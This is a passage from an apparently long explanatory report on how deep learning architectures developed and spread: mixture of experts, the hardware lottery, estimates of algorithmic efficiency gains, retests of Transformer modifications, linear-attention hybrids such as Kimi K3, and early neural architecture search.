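Shazeer and colleagues pooled the examples from all the devices in a cluster, so that with 32 devices each expert in this illustration would get 32 examples. They made the experts large enough that the devices spent more time computing than moving data. They also added penalties for uneven use, because the router tended to send more examples to a few experts, which then trained faster and were sent still more. On a benchmark of 829 million words of news text, their least computationally demanding model beat the best published result after the same number of passes through the data, using 6% of the computation.

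Wide adoption still took until about 2025. One step was the Switch Transformer of 2021, which simplified the router to pick one expert per token. Hardware and software support is still developing. According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), GPUs increasingly depend on special operations and compiler support to keep utilization high when models use mixture-of-experts routing.

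An automated searcher that could change only the network's design would probably have rejected mixture of experts in 2017, because a straightforward implementation would have been slow. To find the benefit, it would have needed control over how the cluster distributed work and a dataset large enough for the extra capacity to help. In 1991, no searcher could have shown the benefit that matters today, because the necessary data and hardware didn't exist.

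### The recurring steps and the hardware lottery

These histories suggest a sequence in which a precursor contains the key mechanism, someone simplifies it, the simpler version suits the available hardware, and that version wins on a benchmark the field respects.

All three cases had a precursor and a win on a respected benchmark. Only ResNet was clearly a simplification. The Transformer was simpler than recurrent translators but more complex than the 2016 inference model, and the 2017 mixture of experts was more complex than its precursors. Mixture of experts spread slowly even after its benchmark win.

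*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave the third step its name. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation and deep convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Progress came only after researchers started using GPUs, which companies had built for video games and film graphics. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats in images. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

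Hooker also suggested that hardware may have held back capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on different hardware, and Hooker acknowledged that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

The Transformer may have succeeded because it suited the software and hardware available. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot-product attention over the kind used in 2014 partly because fast matrix-multiplication code already existed for it. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compares Transformers with graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. A Transformer does the same on a graph that links every token to every other. Its dense matrix operations suit GPUs, while ordinary graph networks are orders of magnitude slower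 to train on current hardware.

Hardware explains the other two cases less well. Highway networks and ResNets both run efficiently on GPUs, so ResNet's advantage must lie mostly in training. Mixture of experts fitted GPUs badly, but engineers made it work. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also points out that architectures that lost the hardware lottery weren't necessarily better. An automated searcher that ranks designs by GPU training time would favour the same kinds of design as human researchers, whatever their other merits.

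### Thirteen breakthroughs and their precursors

The 2026 essay on 13 AI breakthroughs argues for a broader version of this pattern, in which every paper that changed deep learning simplified a precursor that had appeared 2 to 18 months earlier with 90% of the core idea. The essay adds that the next breakthrough may therefore already exist in an overcomplicated recent paper.

The claimed range does not fit all of the essay's own examples. Three of the 13 gaps are longer than 18 months:

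- The Chinchilla paper, which corrected an earlier rule for balancing a language model's size against its training data, came about 26 months after that rule.
- LoRA, a cheap way to adapt a trained model, came about 28 months after the method it simplified.
- Flow matching, a way to train image generators, came about four years after its listed precursor. The essay offers a different comparison that shortens the gap to two years, which is still too long.

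The median gap is 12 months, both for all 13 pairs and for the four that are architectures, but the gap depends largely on which precursor is chosen. For the Transformer, the essay counts from the 2016 inference model. Counting from the 2014 attention paper would make the gap 33 months. Almost any breakthrough can be matched with a recent precursor, because most research builds on something published in the previous year or two. Mixture of experts, which is not among the 13, would fall outside the range whether the count started in 1991 or 2013.

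The list also mixes architectures with training methods, and some pairs are poorly described as simplifications. AlexNet's main advance over its precursor, for example, was success on a larger and harder benchmark. The essay says that the 2016 inference model had no self-attention, but the model's optional step was self-attention, so this precursor was closer to the Transformer than the essay suggests.

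The most serious problem is that the essay chose its breakthroughs after they had succeeded. It leaves out complicated papers that nobody simplified and simplified versions that didn't succeed. The list is decent evidence that successful ideas have close precursors, but it can't show how often a promising precursor leads to a breakthrough. Simplifying recent papers, as the essay advises, is a sensible search strategy, but its success rate is unknown.

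### Does the Transformer's success narrow the search?

Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, co-invented the Transformer, argues that the success of current AI systems makes the next architecture harder to find. Researchers can keep making progress by adjusting the standard components, so they have little incentive to look elsewhere, even though these systems still state falsehoods confidently, struggle with new situations and use a lot of energy. Jones argued in a 2025 talk that the strength of the current approach has stifled the research freedom that produced it.

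The company adds that a new paradigm may look worse at first, and notes that neural networks existed for decades before they began to beat the alternatives in many fields in the mid-2010s. In September 2026 it announced a research group whose members can pursue speculative ideas without pressure to raise benchmark scores.

One reply is that the architectures in these histories did not need such protection. ResNet and the Transformer beat the standard designs on established benchmarks in their first papers, and both came from large companies that already used neural networks heavily. The dominant approach also helped by supplying the GPUs, the software and many of the components. People have continued to modify the Transformer despite its success, for example by building recurrent hybrids.

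This reply is strongest for designs close to the current one. ResNet and the Transformer succeeded, and looking only at successes leaves out ideas that researchers dropped because of poor early results. Neural networks themselves fit Sakana AI's account well, because their supporters persisted for decades despite worse results. But the company did not measure how much exploratory research has declined or how often a design that starts out worse ends up better. It also concedes that scaling current systems might be enough to reach human-level AI. Its argument is a reasonable case for funding some speculative work, but weak evidence that researchers are missing a better architecture.

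The same trade-off applies to automated search. A search that keeps only designs that beat the current best could have found ResNet if it tested deep enough networks, but in 1990 it would probably have discarded neural networks.

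## How much each innovation improved training efficiency

Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer probably accounts for most of the training efficiency that language models gained between 2012 and 2023. Most other changes that researchers have tested one at a time improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on very small models, and applying it to large models requires a long extrapolation.

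### Gain as a function of computation

A compute-equivalent gain can depend on how much computation the comparison uses, so a function f(C) describes it better than a single number. If the old method needs C FLOPs to reach some loss, the new one needs C/f(C) to reach the same loss. For example, if an LSTM needs 10¹⁸ FLOPs and a Transformer needs 4 × 10¹⁶, then f(10¹⁸) = 25. The improvement is scale-independent if f is the same at every value of C, and scale-dependent otherwise.

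Loss curves explain why f might change. When developers increase model size and data together, the loss usually falls toward a floor E along a power law:

L − E = aC^(−α)

The floor exists because no model can predict text perfectly. Write a and α for the old method and a′ and α′ for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

The gain is constant if the exponents are equal and grows with C if the new method has the larger exponent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). With these values the gain grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computation rises tenfold.

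### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Most later researchers try to explain this estimate. To produce it, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 published results on standard text-prediction benchmarks and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data counts for more every year.

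If that rate had held over the whole period, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times more efficient. Ho and colleagues give the period as 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues give it as 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and noted that they did not see a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data.

They also estimated that the Transformer improved efficiency 7.2 times (3.3 to 45.7) for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Because gains multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, and on that scale 7.2 is about a fifth of 22,000. This share may be too low, because their model lets Transformers lower the loss by a fixed proportion but gives them the same exponents as older networks. An advantage that grew with scale would therefore tend to show up in the yearly trend instead.

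### Testing the changes one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained it on web text and swapped one part at a time for an alternative. For every version, they retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They compared how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

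| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each sub-layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position signals instead of the 2017 sine pattern | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization, instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| One learning-rate schedule instead of another | under 1.05 |

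The optimizer and the schedule are not architectural, so the architectural gains are smaller still.

The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reverted the activation function, normalization, position signals and schedule together to produce a "Retro" Transformer close to the 2017 design. The modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro version, although multiplying the separate gains would predict 3.55 times. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with a predicted 21.7 times.

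They attribute this to the parts of a modern design working well together, so that removing one hurts more than adding it to an old design helps. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes, while single training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, but both methods put the combined gain well below the product.

### Two changes that grew with scale

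Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers ranging from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs ranging from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. The 29-fold figure probably involves some extrapolation, because the fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to reach a loss of 4.4, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the LSTM runs in an earlier version of the study below 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

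The modern and Retro Transformers had nearly equal exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, and so did Transformers trained with different optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treated these changes as scale-independent. But over an extrapolation from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOPs, even the gap between 0.089 and 0.093 would multiply the gain by about 1.8.

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide computation between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional computation on larger models and much less on more data. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models, assuming that the Chinchilla rule is right and that developers had previously followed Kaplan's. Their formula gives almost no gain at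 10¹⁹ FLOPs and a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

At that 2023 scale, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with a 2017-style Transformer. Scale-independent changes contribute another 2.6-fold, including an estimated factor of 2 for mixture of experts taken from other papers. Together with the Chinchilla correction, these gains multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of this total and the Chinchilla correction for 16%. The total is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could make up the difference.

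By the same accounting, algorithms improved much less for small training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the estimated improvement over the period is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies for a decade.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers with no further algorithmic change. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at 2 times that of ordinary Transformers.

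### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments stop more than four orders of magnitude short of the 2023 scale. Anson Ho, the first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, wrote in the Epoch AI article that an earlier version involved "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He still thought the results gave considerable support to scale dependence.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is by widening and narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25%. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the curves fixed to the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they did not. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in every case, partly because the test holds the other changes at 2.6.

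The measured gap between LSTMs and Transformers could be too large or too small. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But all the models read sequences of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that longer texts may favour Transformers.

The total has also changed between versions. Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gave 6,930 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an earlier figure of 21,400 times for 2017 to 2025. Some of the difference comes from the end date, since a larger final training run produces a larger gain. The share that comes from the two scale-dependent changes has been much steadier. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, put it at 91% in a summary of an earlier version that extrapolated to 2025. The share is more useful than the total, which is a rough order of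 magnitude.

### Disputes over the rate of progress

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that the 22,000 figure may be biased because Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms in any given year. Some developers are ahead of others, and the quality of their algorithms may affect how much data they use. The method understates progress if developers with better algorithms use more data, and overstates it if they use less because they need less. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

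Whitfill made a first-pass estimate that the rate is about nine times too high. The exponent that links loss to the amount of data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues' method put it at about 0.04. Ho called the criticism potentially devastating. But a rate nine times lower would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold, the ninth root of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain from the Transformer alone on tiny models, so the full correction is almost certainly too big.

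Steven Byrnes (2026) estimated in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the core learning algorithm has probably improved by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. The estimate combines a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2 for tricks they left out. It also excludes better data, hardware-specific engineering and the methods that made long inputs practical. Byrnes has never trained a language model and relied heavily on the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, so the estimate does not independently confirm their results.

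Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in 2025, guessing that progress amounted to a factor of about 4 a year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10.

Byrnes read this as implying a gain of at least 3,000 times over seven years and suspected double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their peak speed that it can use might drop from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although it has only recovered its earlier efficiency. A commenter on Byrnes's article pointed out that Amodei was guessing the current rate, which may be higher than the average over seven years. Amodei can see unpublished work that Byrnes cannot, but he didn't list the multipliers. The public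 evidence fits Byrnes's figure better, though it can't rule out large secret gains.

The broadest estimates also count improvements in data and in post-training, the training that follows basic text prediction. Ho's best guess for the combined improvement is about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16 to 60 times a year from models' benchmark scores. Architecture probably explains little of this. Ho noted that 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs aren't that different. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with improvements in training data over the same years. They wrote that a naive reading of their result credits most of the progress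 from 2019 to 2024 to better data.

### Is mixture of experts scale-dependent?

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts, because it is hard to implement and measure at small scale. They estimated a constant 2x gain, but more specialised work suggests that the gain grows.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran over 100 training experiments on models with up to 3.7 billion total parameters. Aidan Clark and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that ordinary Transformers overtake mixtures of experts beyond a certain size. Krajewski and colleagues traced that result to the use of a fixed amount of training data, which left larger models undertrained. They increased the data with model size and split each expert into smaller ones so that the router could match tokens to experts more precisely. Their fitted curves give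 an efficiency gain of 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOPs and more than 40 times past 10²⁵, though the second figure lies far beyond their experiments.

Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They kept the computation per token fixed and varied how many experts the router could choose from. A larger pool lowered the loss at every compute budget they tried, and the gain over an ordinary Transformer grew with the budget. Their formula predicted an efficiency gain of more than 7 times at 10²² FLOPs. To test this, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture of experts that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters at a time, and an ordinary Transformer with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture of experts did slightly better with less than a seventh of the computation.

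The estimate of 7 is more credible than the estimate of 20, because Tian and colleagues confirmed it with a direct comparison near the scale of interest. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, cautions that in some conditions adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged, so the gain would not depend on scale.

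Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues therefore understate the role of scale. Replacing their 2 with 7 would raise their total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 12,000, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to about 97%. This rough calculation assumes that the gains multiply fully, but the tests on small models suggest they don't.

### A few large events and many small ones

These measurements support counting default replacements, major innovations and component changes separately. The Transformer, the only default replacement in the language-model record, improved training efficiency 352-fold at the 2023 scale. Mixture of experts, a major innovation, improved it between 2-fold and 7-fold, and every component change that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved it less than 2-fold. Matching the Transformer would take about 32 separate 1.2-fold improvements, even if none of them overlapped.

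Small models show the same lopsided pattern. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and in the contest's medium-sized division most records improved only modestly on the previous one.

The 352 figure for the large event includes attention and residual connections, which the dated record counts as separate major innovations, because the LSTM baseline had one recurrent layer and no attention. Nobody has divided the 352 among these innovations, and tests on combined changes suggest there may be no clean way to separate their effects.

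An innovation's value also changes after it appears. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the LSTM-to-Transformer gain at about 77 times at 2017 levels of computation and 352 times at 2023 levels. A steady eight-month halving time is therefore possible with very few discoveries, because the same discovery yields larger gains as training runs grow. A forecast that treats the halving time as a rate of invention would predict too many large architectural advances.

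The skew may also partly reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that people found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up computation. With a fixed budget, they might have found more that favour small training runs. Gundlach acknowledges that the 2025 study chose changes that had proved important historically, which favours those that kept working as models grew. The study offers little evidence about ideas that helped only small models, or that looked unpromising in small tests but would have helped later.

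## How many proposed architectures were adopted

Few of the proposed changes to the Transformer have become standard. A 2021 retest of 51 variants suggests that about one in ten well-known ideas did, and the share among all published proposals is probably much lower. No design without attention has replaced the Transformer, although most layers in some leading open models are now linear-attention or state-space layers.

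### Retests of published changes

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) rebuilt published Transformer variants in a single codebase at Google, with a 223-million-parameter Transformer as the baseline. They kept the training settings fixed and held either the parameter count or the computation roughly constant. They scored each variant on its loss after pretraining, on three language tasks after further training, and on English-to-German translation.

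Only six of the 51 variants beat the baseline on all five measures: three gated activation functions (including SwiGLU), the simpler normalization RMSNorm, and two forms of mixture of experts. These six represent three ideas, all of which are now standard. Many of the 51 are versions of one another, and grouping them leaves fewer than 30 ideas. The estimate of one in ten comes from dividing the three standard ideas by that total.

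Fedus and colleagues checked whether poor implementation or tuning explained the failures. They wrote to the creators of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed the implementation was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that applies the same layer repeatedly. The best had a loss of 2.265, worse than the baseline's 2.182. They concluded that gains often fail to carry over to other codebases and tasks. The choice of codebase may also have helped some of the techniques that succeeded, since mixture of experts for Transformers came from the same one.

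An idea that fails a retest can still be adopted later. GLM-5.4, a Chinese model from November 2026 with about 750 billion parameters, runs 28 of its layers twice, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. This partly revives the Universal Transformer's idea of reusing layers.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether architectures keep their rankings as models grow, using over 100 models of ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, scored higher than the plain Transformer on the SuperGLUE language-understanding tests at the small size (66.2 against 65.3) but lower at the next size up (70.5 against 74.0). Between the base and large sizes, pretraining loss fell by 2.7% for Performer, an early form of linear attention, and by 8.4% for the plain Transformer.

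The plain Transformer improved fastest with computation, at a fitted slope of 0.54. But slopes predicted adoption poorly. Gated activations had a slope of 0.49 and mixture of experts only 0.23, yet both became standard. Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled their largest mixture of experts badly.

#### The 2026 retest

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each change and averaged its accuracy over 12 standard tests. Across three runs of the unchanged baseline, this average had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

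With 19 comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is about 62%, so Zhao and colleagues divided the threshold by 19. Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, but only two passed the stricter test. One, HybridNorm, moves some of the normalization steps, and its training broke down at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, sets small attention weights to exactly zero and gained 0.9 points. That gain is uncertain, because comparing three Softpick runs directly with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

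The results at 3 billion parameters look better for the proposals. All seven promising changes that completed training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, Zhao and colleagues ran that baseline only once, so one unlucky run could have made all seven look good.

Leading developers use two of the changes that clearly failed in the retest. Attention residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 uses them. Hyper-connections, which carry several residual streams side by side, lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and then broke down at the larger size, but Tencent's own Hy4 uses a form of them. Zhao and colleagues tested a variant of attention residuals and a simplified version of hyper-connections, and they acknowledge that both changes may help only in much larger models. The retest therefore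 probably overstates how many proposals are worthless.

#### Proposals outside the retests

Retests cover only proposals that attracted some attention. The essayist Gwern compiled a broader bibliography on one problem, the quadratic growth of attention's computation with input length. It lists about 90 papers, not counting those on retrieving outside documents. In mid-2023, Gwern judged that no variant had superseded the standard Transformer in more than a few niches. By late 2026, three approaches on the list had reached leading open models: sparse attention, linear attention and state-space layers. In each case, the version in use came years after the first papers.

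### Components that became standard

Raschka's gallery includes 31 open-weight models dated between 26 August and 23 November 2026. The counts in the table come from those entries, which are a curated selection rather than a complete list. The 2024 dates are based on Zhao and colleagues' description of the standard design shared by Llama 3, Gemma 2 and other models. These dates are the latest possible, because some of the components were already common earlier.

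| Change | What it does | Published | General use | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture of experts | Runs a few of many feed-forward blocks for each token | 2017 | 2025 (26 of 31 models in late 2026) | 8 |
| Normalization before each sub-layer | Makes deep networks easier to train | 2019 | by 2021 | 2 |
| RMSNorm | Simplifies normalization | 2019 | by 2024 | up to 5 |
| Sparse attention | Lets each token attend to only part of the text | 2019 | by 2026 (24 of 31) | up to 7 |
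| SwiGLU | Adds a gate to the feed-forward block | 2020 | by 2024 | up to 4 |
| Rotary position encoding | Rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position | 2021 | by 2024 | up to 3 |
| Grouped-query attention | Shares keys and values among several query heads | 2023 | by 2024 | 1 |
| Gated attention | Scales the output of attention with a learned gate | 2025 | by 2026 (16 of 31) | 1 |

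Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, saves memory by storing keys and values in compressed form. Grouped-query attention also saves memory, and 30 of the 31 models use one or the other.

Mixture of experts and sparse attention, the two slowest changes to be adopted, needed the most engineering. Sparse attention was also less useful until developers wanted models that could read very long texts. Many of the 31 models accept about a million tokens, and only two use full attention in every layer.

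Sparse attention changes which tokens can exchange information directly, so it meets the definition of a major innovation. Adding it to the six settled events since 2012 makes seven, which raises the rate from 0.40 to 0.47 a year.

Gated attention spread quickly despite weak evidence from the small-scale retest. Zhao and colleagues tested it together with QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys, and found a gain of 0.3 points, which was within the noise. Developers may have adopted it for benefits that the 12 tests did not measure, such as steadier training.

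### State-space models, linear attention and hybrids

Designs without full attention do best in small models. In a comparison that Fichtl and colleagues compiled in 2025, RWKV-7, a recurrent model with 1.5 billion parameters, beat the similarly sized Transformer Qwen2.5 on five of seven tests but scored much lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (43.3% against 60.9%). They caution that the models had different training data. Their comparison of models with 14 to 70 billion parameters included hybrids but no models entirely without full attention.

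Linear attention has advanced furthest since then. Ordinary attention has to keep every earlier token's key and value, so this store grows with the text. Without the softmax step, a model can add up the products of keys and values in advance and keep only the running total, a matrix S:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the key, value and query of token t. The matrix never grows, so each new token takes the same amount of computation. But the matrix can store only a limited number of facts, and new entries interfere with old ones. Later versions reduce the interference by erasing a key's old value before writing the new one, and by using gates to control what the matrix keeps.

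Zhang et al. (2025), at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published a version of this kind, Kimi Delta Attention, in *Kimi Linear* on October 30, 2025. The paper calls it a "drop-in replacement" for full attention. Less than nine months later, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use latent attention over the whole text. In the 69 layers, each head uses a single 128 × 128 matrix instead of the growing store, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. By October 2026, the GLM and Ling families each had a model with Kimi Delta Attention.

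K3 is the best candidate for an alternative architecture that has led a major benchmark. On July 16, 2026, it topped the WebDev Arena, where users compare coding results without knowing which model produced them. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes this as the first time an open model had beaten every closed one on a blind coding benchmark. In its own announcement (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot also reported a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, but credited it to better data and training methods as well as the new architecture, so the gain from linear attention alone is unclear.

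Of the 31 recent models in Raschka's gallery, seven combine attention with linear-attention or state-space layers, and one more combines it with short convolutions. Three of the 15 models with at least 500 billion parameters are hybrids, and two of those three are versions of K3. Hybrids make up well under half of both groups, so they probably do not yet qualify as a major innovation, even though Bandarkar and colleagues called them the leading paradigm. All 31 models use attention.

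There is now less theoretical reason to expect this to last. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) proved that any model whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text length must fail at some tasks that compare documents. The proof assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. An AI system at OpenAI refuted that conjecture in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the proof no longer rules anything out. The limit on how much a fixed-size memory can store does not depend on the conjecture, so it is still a good reason to keep some attention layers.

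### The Frankle–Rush wager

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a bet on whether the Transformer will keep its lead. Frankle wins if, on January 1, 2027, a "Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing.

The 98% Metaculus forecast mentioned earlier was for a similar question about "transformer models". It dates from November 2025, up from 72% in October 2024 and 90% in February 2025. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the wager itself, put the chance at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Every Transformer is also Transformer-like, so the wager should be the easier of the two to win, and the wording cannot explain Manifold's lower odds. Manifold's traders may have worried more about how the bet would be settled. All of these forecasts predate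 Kimi K3.

The bet does not define "Transformer-like", so hybrids make it hard to settle. A Manifold trader asked Rush about mixture of experts and reported that it counts as long as the experts are Transformers. Another trader asked about Jamba, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers, but nobody reported an answer from either bettor.

Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, defines a Transformer as a model in which attention layers, including linear attention, do most of the mixing of information between tokens. K3 qualifies because all 93 of its layers use some form of attention. It would not qualify if only full attention counted, because only 24 of its layers use it. A recent Nemotron model from Nvidia meets neither definition, since it has eight attention layers and 40 state-space layers.

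The bet's outcome probably doesn't depend on whether K3 fits the definition, because K3 led one leaderboard at its launch but trailed the best closed models overall. Frankle would probably lose only if the developers of those closed models revealed that they had moved away from attention, and none had done so by early December 2026.

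## Neural architecture search in fixed search spaces

From 2017 to 2019, automated search produced some of the most accurate image classifiers. The searches rearranged operations that people had already invented, and none of the resulting designs replaced a default architecture. Two studies from 2019 found that random designs from the same search spaces were nearly as accurate as the ones the searches had picked. Automated search also produced more efficient models for phones, and those gains have held up better.

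### A controller that learns to design networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) first searched a space of convolutional networks. For each layer, the search chose a filter height and a filter width, each from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 options per layer, or more than 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, not counting connections that skip layers.

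The search strategy used a controller, a small LSTM that generated each design as a sequence of choices a₁, …, a_T, sampling each choice from probabilities that depended on the earlier ones. To estimate performance, Zoph and Le trained every proposed network for 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward R was the cube of the highest accuracy from the last five passes. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so 94% and 95% become rewards of 0.831 and 0.857.

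The goal is to find controller parameters θ that maximise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[R]. Ordinary training can't do this directly, because accuracy is not a smooth function of choices such as filter size. Zoph and Le used a rule from 1992 called REINFORCE, which estimates the direction of improvement from a batch of m sampled networks:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

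Here Rₖ is the reward of network k, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. The update makes every choice in a network's string more likely if the network's reward is above b, and less likely if it is below. Good and bad choices in the same string get the same credit, so the controller needs many samples to tell them apart.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best had an error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10, and adding 40 filters to each layer by hand lowered this to 3.65%. DenseNet-BC, a human design, had an error of 3.46%, although Zoph and Le noted that it used a parameter-saving operation that their networks did not. One 15-layer design had many skip connections, much like a residual network, and removing them raised its error from 5.50% to 7.97%. At most, the search rediscovered skip connections, since Zoph and Le had added them to the search space after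 seeing them in modern human designs.

They also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that updates a recurrent network's running state. The controller tried about 15,000 of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ cells in the space. On Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, a model using the best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. That model had 54 million parameters, and a version with 25 million scored 64.0. By 2018, other researchers had tuned an ordinary LSTM with 24 million parameters to reach 58.8.

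These cells could only add or multiply values and apply one of four simple functions to the result. The search could not produce attention either, although Zoph and Le's controller used attention to choose skip connections. The Transformer appeared seven months later.

### Searching for a cell instead of a whole network

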